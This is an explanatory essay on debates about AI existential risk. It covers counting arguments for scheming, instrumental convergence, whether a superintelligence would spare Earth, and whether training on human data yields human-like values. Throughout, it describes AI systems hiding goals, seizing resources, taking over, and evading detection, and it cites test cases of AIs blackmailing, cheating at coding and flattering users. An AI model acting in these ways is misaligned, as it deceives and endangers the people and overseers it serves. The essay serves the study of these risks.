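Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, applied this to goals in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. An instruction to pursue whatever the next bits happen to describe is shorter than an instruction to pursue a particular goal, such as helpfulness. Suppose, for illustration, that the first takes 5 bits and the second 30. Programs with arbitrary goals then outnumber the helpful ones by 2^25, or about 34 million to one. But a program with an arbitrary goal scores well only if it can also plan far ahead and hide its goal. If that took another 40 bits, the helpful programs would outnumber these schemers by 2^15, or about 33,000 to one. Byrnes argued that the dispute is about powerful AIs, which will be able to plan and deceive whatever their goals, so a schemer needs no extra bits for those abilities. He agreed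 that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting provides negligible evidence of doom.

Belrose objected that training a neural network is nothing like picking a program at random. Hubinger conceded that random programs are a poor guide to networks, and said one should count using the theoretical model closest to real training. He admitted that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such models.

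Carlsmith defended counting possibilities as a way to reason when you know very little. If you know only that Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it is sensible to guess Chinese. Suppose you then learn that he went golfing last week, though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting would have misled you about his leisure, but it may still be the best way to guess where he ate. Carlsmith agreed that good evidence about Bob's tastes, or about what training favours, should quickly outweigh the count. Belrose and Pope offered some evidence about training. They said, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

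They also doubt that an AI would have a separate goal that could be counted. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given more plans to choose from, they argue, the system would find ones that exploit quirks in the rating, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the management. Carlsmith replied that people, at least, have explicit goals that explain what they do. He gave the example of buying a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and argued that an AI that plans in this way would have a goal in the sense that matters.

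In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one commenter said that under almost any way of choosing an AI at random, friendly ones would be extremely rare unless someone built a lot of specific information into the choice. The post's author replied that of all the strings of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet evolution produces legs easily, because they are useful. How rare something is among the possibilities doesn't tell us how hard it is to select for, and the author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to select for AIs that don't kill us. The author still allows that counting provides some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny.

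Training also supplies specific information about the intended goal, and sometimes a little is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The AI learned to go right, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Putting the coin in random places in only a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. But the researchers knew which two goals their training had failed to distinguish, and could easily see which one the AI was pursuing.

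## 2022 to 2026: would an indifferent superintelligence leave people alive?

Suppose training fails in the way Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and the first superintelligence gives people no weight at all. It would not want anyone dead, but some people expect it to kill everyone while pursuing something else, much as a farmer who ploughs a field kills the animals nesting in it.

Soares thinks an indifferent superintelligence could kill people in several ways. Living things contain energy that it could use. By his rough recollection, burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. The AI might also kill people indirectly, by surrounding the Sun with collectors and keeping all the light, which would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks killing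 them would be easier for the AI than watching them forever.

All this assumes the AI wants more energy or more security than it already has. Instrumental convergence is supposed to justify that assumption even if nobody knows the AI's final goal.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in two 2008 papers, arguing that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom kept the idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and may resist. In his version, a means is convergent if having it would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue it, and more intelligent agents are more likely to see that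 it would help.

An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. But Bostrom noted that software can copy itself, so an AI might not care what happened to any one copy as long as something with the same goal continued to exist. He therefore thought that keeping its goal was in a sense more fundamental than survival.

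Greater intelligence usually helps too, because it leads to better decisions, but it has drawbacks, and an agent may not always need more of it. An agent that can consult a reliable expert may not need to know much itself, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Bostrom expected an agent to value intelligence most if it had open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the whole future.

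Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. Whether a technology is better depends on the agent's goals and circumstances, as it did for the handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms.

A superintelligence's demand for resources matters most for human survival. People often want wealth for status, but Bostrom thought even a machine with no rivals and nobody to impress would have reason to acquire more than it needed to run itself, because advanced technology could turn almost any matter and energy to almost any purpose. Getting more would also become easier. An agent could colonise much of the observable universe by launching one spacecraft that built copies of itself from what it found. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material for defences, or for computers to work out how to run the planet better.

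A modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could repeatedly check that it had counted correctly. If each check halves its remaining doubt, the doubt never reaches zero. As long as the agent has nothing better to do and checking has no relevant downside, it keeps checking and keeps acquiring the means to check. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a lazy AI that is satisfied with any good enough result. It could build a second AI that isn't lazy, since that would also be good enough.

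Bostrom allowed that agents without easy ways to gather resources may not try, and that agents that arrive late may find that others have taken everything. He also said that convergence lets us predict an agent's intermediate goals, but not what it will do to achieve them. But he concluded that an AI that only wanted to calculate pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. He wrote in a footnote that humans might be threats and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

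### How much the argument supports

Bostrom's argument was informal, and others have since tried to prove something similar. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad lists theorems published between 2015 and 2023 and questions what they imply about existential risk.

A simplified example shows why a proof seems possible. An agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Suppose its goal scores the four outcomes at random. Each is equally likely to score highest, so the agent has a 75 per cent chance of preferring to stay on. If staying on offers 99 outcomes, the chance is 99 per cent.

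J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, also starts from randomly selected desires and uses decision theory to work out what an agent with them would tend to choose. He finds that the agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, because a gamble averages good results with bad ones and so is seldom the best option. It also tends to keep its desires, as Bostrom said, and to favour choices that leave it with more choices later. Gallow does not find a general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Random desires can be about anything, including how an agent gets its resources, so the agent is as likely to dislike mining as to like what the mine would produce. He concludes that these results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

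One reader of Gallow's draft objected to his assumption that how much an agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. In practice, agents tend to value similar outcomes similarly. This tendency can also weaken the case for convergence. If the three outcomes in the example are so alike that they always get the same score, the chance that the agent prefers to stay on falls from 75 to 50 per cent. The same reader objected to any talk of "most goals", much as critics of the counting argument do.

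The objection seems right, and it affects both sides. Gallow's result weakens the inference that an AI will want everything when we know nothing about its goal. It doesn't make a paperclip maximiser safer, because more steel helps it make more paperclips.

An AI that wants resources might still not find it worthwhile to seize them. Suppose it expects 10 units of whatever it values if it cooperates with people, 100 if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. An AI slightly more capable than people might well cooperate, while one that could take over easily would have much less reason to.

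*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues against the claim that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. This is a good objection if instrumental rationality requires only that an agent serve whatever goals it has at each moment. It doesn't apply to an agent that judges whole futures by its present goal, like the planner that didn't switch scoring rules. Critics have replied that developers may well build agents of this kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't.

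Arepo (2026), who ran the informal polls about orthogonality, makes a broader attack in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo says that predictions like instrumental convergence, made by reasoning about broad categories before there is any evidence, have rarely come true. Arepo finds the concept's definition so unclear that it may not predict anything, and thinks that even on the best available interpretation it has been a poor guide to how AIs behave. Arepo also warns that giving the idea too much weight may cause harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

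The complaint about vagueness is fair. The claim that "many intelligent agents" will seek resources in "a wide range of situations" is hard to refute, because any agent that doesn't can count as an exception. But the claim is still coherent, and Bostrom did say what makes a means convergent. The two sides also read recent events differently. Arepo criticises people who use instrumental convergence to explain the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, whereas *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026) describes that summer's AI agents as coordinating to acquire resources and internet access.

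### The price of a little sunlight

Some people accept that a superintelligence would want resources but think the solar system has enough of them that it could leave the Earth alone and lose very little. Yudkowsky (2024) disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors all the way round the Sun. To keep the Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap. The size of the gap follows from the Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. The Earth blocks a disc of light, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere, so

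share of sunlight = (π × radius²) ÷ (4π × distance²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that is $77.18.

Yudkowsky argues that being able to afford something isn't a reason to buy it. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he doesn't send it to everyone who would like it. If he gave $77 to one thing after another, he would run out of money after doing so about 2.2 billion times, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on. An indifferent AI would likewise have slightly less of what it wanted if it left the gap, and it would gain nothing by doing so.

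The argument works against the claim that the size of the solar system alone would save us. As Yudkowsky points out, an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take much more energy, but still a tiny share of the Sun's output.

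The $77 figure also applies only to an AI that already controls the Sun. While its factories were still confined to the Earth, people would occupy a large share of everything it could reach, so it would have to give up far more to leave them alone. An AI willing to give up the equivalent of $77 for people might not be willing to give up half of what it had. People would also be most dangerous to it then, because it would have fewer defences against a rival.

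Yudkowsky also considers whether developers could build an AI that stopped once it had a few gigawatts. He thinks companies want systems that solve hard problems, which takes persistence. A company whose AI went off into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody would consider it a failure and build another. This makes it unlikely that every superintelligence would limit itself in this way, though a company might still prefer a system that works persistently at its assigned task and then stops.

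### Paying for the sunlight

People might give an indifferent AI a reason to spare them by trading with it. Economists have a well-known argument that trade benefits both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs six hours to make 10 hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs ten hours to make either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns, swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs and makes its other 15 hot dogs itself, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

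The calculation compares only trading and not trading, but Freedonia could also take Sylvania's land. It would gain by doing so if it could get more from the land than it gets from Sylvania's hot dogs. Horses were useful to people for thousands of years, but once there were cars, many horses did work worth less than their hay cost, and their numbers fell dramatically. For an AI to do better by trading with people than by taking their resources, people would have to use the Earth's sunlight to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI itself could, which Yudkowsky says would be odd. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could take its trading partners apart and use the material to build better ones. He notes that many of today's horses are alive because people like horses.

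A subtler kind of trade relies on an AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. Bostrom noted in 2012 that a superintelligence might think another superintelligence was simulating it, and that this could change what it had reason to do. Suppose people somewhere else have built an AI that serves them well. They could simulate AIs that have just taken over and reward those that spare their makers. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people in case it was.

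Sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources that even a small chance of a reward could justify it. If the AI gave a one-in-a-million chance to being in a simulation where sparing people would increase its resources by a thousandth, the expected gain would be one part in a billion, about twice what it would lose by leaving people their sunlight. But the calculation includes only watchers who want people to live. Others might reward the AI for something else, and it would have to guess how common each kind was. Bostrom thought such considerations complicated his argument in ways nobody fully understood, which is a reason not to rely on them to conclude either that the AI would spare people or that it wouldn't.

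Yudkowsky sometimes mentions a related possibility, that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Soares agrees that an AI might keep records of people's brains for distant buyers. He doesn't find this very comforting, and says most people he meets would count the destruction of their bodies as death even if a computer later ran a copy of them.

### Could an AI care very slightly?

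An AI that cared about people even a little would not need anything in return for leaving them alive. Paul Christiano made the best-known case for this in the comments on Soares's 2023 essay *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*. He described a very weak form of kindness, a willingness to spend a tiny part of one's resources helping weaker creatures get what they want. He thinks humans have it, because they care a little about what cows want even though they kill cows when that helps them achieve something. He estimated that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak creatures existed.

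A very small fraction of the Sun's output could be enough to keep people alive. A millionth is about 2,200 times what the Earth receives, and a billionth is about twice as much as the Earth receives. A trillionth is about 1/450 of the Earth's sunlight. That would not keep the oceans from freezing, but it is nearly 500 times the energy that human bodies use, so an AI might keep people alive in an artificial home. Christiano said that at a billionth he didn't think people had to die at all.

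He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would give humans less than a trillionth of its concern. Humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, give weaker creatures at least a million times that share, so he thought such confidence needed a strong argument. He also thought kindness was more likely in a mind with many separate preferences, since any of them might favour weaker creatures. And because such slight kindness would use almost no resources, he expected there to be little pressure from evolution or training to remove it.

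An obvious objection is that people are singling out kindness after the fact because humans happen to have it, just as a species that liked ice cream might expect its AIs to like ice cream too. Christiano replied that kindness is different because any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would spare it.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten features of human history that may have made people kind, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict each other. He thinks an AI is very unlikely to have a similar history. *Niceness is unnatural* explains that one of these influences is people's fairly good ability to spot those who only pretend to care, which gives an advantage to people whose care others can verify. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten different things each make a species a little kinder, then kindness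 has many possible causes, and other minds will probably have some causes of their own.

He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped people's motives before they were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness lowered the AI's scores, long enough training would remove that kindness. But he thought this would happen only if training included enough situations in which being kind was a real disadvantage. Fierce competition between AIs might have the same effect later.

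### Caring about something slightly different

Soares accepted that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he doubted that an AI that cared slightly about people would care in that way. For example, it might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive their own. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up.

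He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if people met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become creatures that understood friendship. Another commenter loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not have minded a future without chickens.

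Christiano thought this made helping sound much harder than it is. Most people who want to help someone ask what that person would like, and try something else if the person hates the idea. An AI can notice that people don't want to die without having a perfect theory of what is good for them. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a helper who is afraid of doing damage can leave people alone.

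This is a strong reply to the examples about wishes, but a weaker one to a point that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made in the same discussion. He expected kindness towards existing creatures to disappear as a mind thought harder about its values, because it would see no reason to favour them over better creatures it could create. An AI might still like something humanlike, but prefer an idealised version to actual people. One person answered that a kind AI would foresee this, be horrified and avoid it. Habryka replied that the AI might not be horrified, even if we would be.

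During the exchange, Soares became slightly more inclined to think that an AI with accidental goals would keep people and change them to suit itself instead of killing them. He gave this kind of outcome at least a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. Their short answer is "Not in the way that matters." They distinguish between an AI that has all our values but gives them little weight, and one that has only some of our values. The first might give people a small, pleasant corner of the universe, but the second might not, because its other preferences would affect what it did with us. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of malarial mosquitoes, or of larvae that eat other animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also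 want to change it.

The page lists other ways slight caring could go wrong. An AI might enforce the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people, with nearly equal weight, and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a simulated world and leave them alone there, and the first people to master that world would rule it until the stars died. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these in particular.

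The examples show that slight caring doesn't guarantee a good future. They are weaker evidence for extinction, since people survive in most of them. They also raise the possibility, which Christiano set aside, that an AI might care about people in ways they would hate. One participant in the 2023 discussion asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty, and said that death might be preferable. Christiano accepted that possibility and was arguing only against the claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for raw materials.

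### Survival without control

Much of this disagreement is about what happens to people after they lose control, which few of those involved expect them to regain. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone would die, and think an AI would be unlikely to keep even a small group of happy people alive. If it did leave people a millionth or a billionth of the universe, they add, losing the rest would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Christiano estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, mainly through rapid industrialisation and conflict. He thought people should strongly avoid a takeover even if it killed nobody, because it would probably be irreversible.

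*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers a more hopeful view of survival. It says that if AI development continues on its current course, a likely result is that people live on, perhaps very well, but with a tiny share of the available resources and no prospect of more. This could happen if AIs valued human welfare at least slightly and could provide for it with few resources. The essay still allows for catastrophe or extinction during the transition.

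Alignment researchers are trying to bring about a future in which people survive and have a say in what happens next, and none of these outcomes offers both. Christiano wanted people who warn about AI to stop saying that takeover means certain death, because he thought the claim was wrong and made them look unreasonable. He didn't think the correction made takeover much less alarming. He estimated that losing control of the future with a 50 per cent chance of dying is about 70 per cent as alarming as losing it with a 90 per cent chance.

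## 2023 to 2026: does training on human writing change the question?

Christiano hoped AIs would show slight kindness, partly because humans show some. Today's AI systems are more closely connected to humans than an alien would be, since developers train them on human writing. Many critics think this undermines the pessimists' case, because even if strange minds are possible, developers don't build an AI by picking one at random.

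### The human-data objection

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by people who were arguing, apologising, giving advice or writing to their children. Predicting what they will write is hard without some grasp of what they want and think is right. Developers then adjust the model according to human judgements of its answers. By the time the model is impressive, it has learned mostly from people, and it learned to reason from the same text that expresses their values. One participant in a forum debate asked why anyone would expect a model to learn the reasoning but not the values.

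Carlsmith thinks a language model is more likely to care about helpfulness and honesty because it learns these concepts early in its training, and later training can then give it motives based on them. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't have made our ancestors aim at genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith grants that a model could understand honesty without caring about it.

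In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compare training with upbringing. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Like Pope, they stress that training adjusts a network directly, while natural selection can't directly adjust a brain. They therefore expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what developers get.

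If the objection is right, the independence claim is false, because knowing that a laboratory trained a model on human text and human ratings gives us evidence about the model's goals. The possibility version of the thesis survives, since some other process could still produce a brilliant system that wanted paperclips. In the forum debate, one participant illustrated this with very intelligent octopuses, which might feel quite differently from us about mothers dying for their young. On this view, intelligence alone gives no reason to expect good motives, but the training data might.

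Beren Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive* adds a technical reason to expect skills and goals to be mixed together. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning have no separate part that holds the goal. They learn directly which actions earn reward. Because they do most of their computation during training, they can act faster than a system that plans each step, and they never have to learn about anything that doesn't affect their reward. But if the reward changes, much of their skill may be useless. Millidge sees full separation of goals from skills as one end of a trade-off, the end that requires more computation.

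Millidge's argument explains why a capable network might be hard to redirect, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's strong version of the thesis. The inefficiency comes from keeping the goal replaceable, so a system trained from the start to make paperclips could be just as efficient as one trained from the start to help people. The argument supports the human-data objection only for skills that came from people.

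### Specifying, understanding and caring

Some of MIRI's early warnings were about machines that did what people asked instead of what they meant. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. In both cases, the instructions left out most of what the person cared about. MIRI used the term "value identification problem" for the task of writing a rule that scores outcomes as people would, and expected the task to be hard because human values are complex.

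Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 showed this problem was easier than MIRI expected. GPT-4 usually did what people intended, and it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. In 2010 someone had remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, a line Yudkowsky said he would try to remember. By 2023 GPT-4 could understand English sentences, but the Earth's future was still undecided.

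MIRI usually answers that it never doubted that an AI would understand human values, and that the difficulty is getting one to care about them. Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected caring to be hard, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argues that GPT-4 does more than understand them, because it also gives its judgements when people ask. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing, so its knowledge would be no use to anyone else. With a model that answers as GPT-4 does, developers could in principle have it score outcomes and use those scores as the goal of another system.

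His reading of the history seems fair. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early, before it could match people at science. Others were less surprised. One person who disagreed with Barnett recalled predicting, around the start of 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for models than other questions. Someone else replied that Barnett was comparing 2023 with 2007, and that anyone who had paid attention to GPT-3 in 2020 would have changed their mind by then.

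A scoring rule as good as an ordinary person's judgement might still be dangerous to optimise. Suppose it mistakes one terrible plan in a million for an excellent one. A person who thinks of ten plans will almost certainly never encounter the error, but a system that searches a billion terrible plans will find about a thousand that pass. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since MIRI's own stories were about failures of common sense. That is a good answer to the charge that he has changed the standard, but it doesn't make the rule safe to optimise.

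The distinction between understanding and caring is also sound, because a successful con artist understands kindness very well without being kind. But developers reward models for what they do as well as for what they say about ethics, so a model's behaviour is also evidence of what it cares about. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count its bad behaviour as evidence about its motives and ignore its good behaviour, and he argues that they should learn from both.

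*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* compares suspecting a friendly AI of hidden motives to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of trying to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, but nobody takes the sinister ones seriously without specific evidence. The comparison helps only if AIs resemble people, because we trust the colleague partly from knowing many other people and seeing that they rarely poison anyone.

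### One predictor, many characters

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that large language models (LLMs) will resemble the people whose writing they are trained on. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website for their book, they say that predicting all sorts of humans is a different task from being one human. A common comparison is that you can predict what people in a bar will say without getting drunk. The same network can continue a sermon, a love letter or a ransom note, and it can't share the values of all three writers.

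In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from the same fact and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. On their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate an enormous range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. A user talking to Claude is mainly talking to that character. The Assistant can have human values in the sense that a character in a story can, even though the network may have none of its own.

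Marks and colleagues cite cases of Claude models writing as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Researchers also gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. It is much more likely that the network represented the character as an AI and produced the kind of secret that AIs have in stories.

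Evidence from inside the networks points the same way. Researchers found a pattern of activity that tracks how Assistant-like a character is. The same pattern exists in networks that have only been pretrained, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. In one comparison of networks before and after the later training, under 1 per cent of the features researchers identified were new. Marks and colleagues caution that familiar features may be easier to find than new ones.

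One way to understand the selection is to treat each training example as evidence about which character is speaking:

new weight of a character = old weight × probability that the character would give the rewarded answer

followed by rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose pretraining leaves the Assistant 90 per cent likely to be an honest adviser and 10 per cent likely to be a flatterer. Raters then reward an answer praising a bad poem, which the adviser would give 20 per cent of the time and the flatterer 80 per cent. The adviser's weight falls to 69 per cent, and after a second such example to 36 per cent. Marks and colleagues think that this picture is somewhat too simple, because later training does seem to add some things that weren't there before. But it explains how a narrow lesson can change a whole personality, as several fine-tuning experiments have found.

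Their account is reassuring only if the Assistant character controls what the system does. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. On one, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. On the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. An intermediate view is that a simple mechanism picks which character to run. If so, training a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might teach it to play a liar, or might make it switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system would deceive people even though no character is lying.

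One of their experiments counts against the purest form of the operating-system view, in which the network is a neutral simulator and should give heads and tails about equally often. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Claude would solve a problem about dice if the coin landed heads, and help to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. It showed a similar preference across 50 versions of the test, while the same network before its later training usually gave each result about half the time. A shoggoth with preferences of its own might behave this way, but so might a network in which the Assistant's traits had spread to other characters.

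The researcher Owain Evans currently guesses that most of the sophisticated agency in today's models operates through characters, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, goes further, saying that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a network that can imitate everyone need not resemble anyone, but this doesn't show that the assistant developers make from it has inhuman goals. That depends on whether anything besides the character is making plans.

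### The monkeys and *Hamlet*

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the human-data objection in *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page on the book's website: "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare a good outcome to a million monkeys typing the collected works of Shakespeare. If you ask for only the first act of *Hamlet*, and change every misspelling to the nearest real word, the monkeys are astronomically more likely to succeed, but they will still fail. If the chance of a good outcome was one in 10^1,000, for example, and human data made it 10^900 times greater, it would still be only one in 10^100.

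They accept that training on human data makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, and that some of those concepts may get mixed into its drives. They doubt that a superintelligence would keep those drives in anything like the form people want, because few possible drives amount to caring about people in the right way. They say today's chatbots already show strange drives, including one that seems to keep psychotic users psychotic.

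The comparison with monkeys fits awkwardly with the fact that language models can write English. An untrained network's output is about as good as the monkeys', but training penalizes the network for each wrong word until it writes fluent prose. As in the dispute over the counting argument, the rarity of good outcomes matters less than whether training corrects bad ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think training doesn't correct motives this way, but the comparison adds nothing to their earlier argument about what training leaves open.

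As evidence of strange drives, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases on their website in which AIs blackmailed someone in a test, cheated at coding, flattered users or produced antisemitic abuse. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that people do all of these things. When the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", it was imitating a historical person. This is a fair point against treating the list as proof of alien motives, but it doesn't prove that the motives are human, since a chatbot might flatter people only because flattery raised its scores in training.

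Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He finds that when AIs have sought power in tests, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task or staying harmless. He had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI pursuing a truly strange long-term goal. But he thinks it quite plausible that these systems' motives would prove alien if we understood how they make decisions, and that the same would be true of more powerful systems built in similar ways.

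### Byrnes on what happens after imitation

Byrnes accepts that human data makes today's language models fairly mild. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that a superintelligence (ASI) will lack this protection unless someone invents a replacement. He reasons that an AI able to found a company and run it for years can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. He knows of only two explanations that work. One is imitation, in which the system learns what a skilled person would do and does that. The other is consequentialism, which here means having preferences about the future and searching for actions that will satisfy them.

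Language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, according to Byrnes, and most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless. Consequentialist methods instead search for whatever achieves the goal. If the goal is for people to be happy, drugging them by force may score well. If the system loses points for lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. Researchers who built such systems before language models became dominant were familiar with this behavior, and in 2020 DeepMind published a post on systems that satisfied their stated goals without doing what their designers intended. Humans are consequentialists too, but evolution gave us social instincts that restrain us. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that nobody yet knows what code would give an AI good social motives.

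Byrnes next argues that imitation can't lead to superintelligence. Since 30,000 BC, people have invented writing, science and industry without examples to copy. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they had made similar progress. To build one new science on top of another, he thinks, they would have to keep changing their own weights and decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. They would have to judge ideas by results, and over the centuries, what they learned that way would far outweigh what they had learned from people. He concludes that either language models will never become superintelligent and some other design will, or developers will make them superintelligent by turning them into consequentialists. Byrnes expects the first, but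 he thinks both lead to ruthlessness by default.

Several commenters challenged Byrnes. One said that a perfect imitation of humans would include how humans invent things, which they manage without being ruthless. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a branch of abstract mathematics, but not how he would master a subject that nobody has written about. The commenter wondered whether good notes could make up for this, since people who forgot everything after an hour might still invent things if they wrote enough down. Byrnes thought not, and gave the example of people who had never seen linear algebra trying to invent it in a relay, with an hour each. He said every newcomer would need more than an hour just to absorb the notes, so nobody would ever add anything.

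A better objection was that developers could keep training the AI's character while it learned. Byrnes's argument depends on human influence shrinking towards nothing, which would happen if people shaped the AI only at the start. If pretraining counts as one unit of learning and each later century adds another, then after 99 centuries pretraining is 1 per cent of the total. But if developers devote 5 per cent of the training in every century to good character, human influence never falls below 5 per cent. The AI might also interpret new experiences through the values it already has, as people do. The commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that this would produce AIs that were both nice and very capable, though he was less confident about superintelligence.

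Whether 5 per cent would be enough depends on how often good character lowers the system's score in the other 95. If honesty and concern for people rarely get in the way of the results it is rewarded for, a small amount of reinforcement might preserve them. If they constantly get in the way, the system has an incentive to appear good in one kind of training and be ruthless in the other. Byrnes asked in reply what exactly would supply the training signal after the AI had gone beyond what people knew, and complained that people who work on language models seldom have an answer.

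He claimed in February 2026 that language models can't make open-ended progress, and later discoveries could refute this more easily than the rest of his argument. Solving hard problems that people had posed would not be enough to refute it, because the models in his sealed world would also have to choose the problems. Even if the claim is wrong, his second possibility remains, in which language models do make open-ended progress by becoming consequentialists. His division into two methods is less secure. The same commenter pointed out that people constantly learn from observations that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor an obviously dangerous pursuit of results.

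### How much comes from reinforcement learning?

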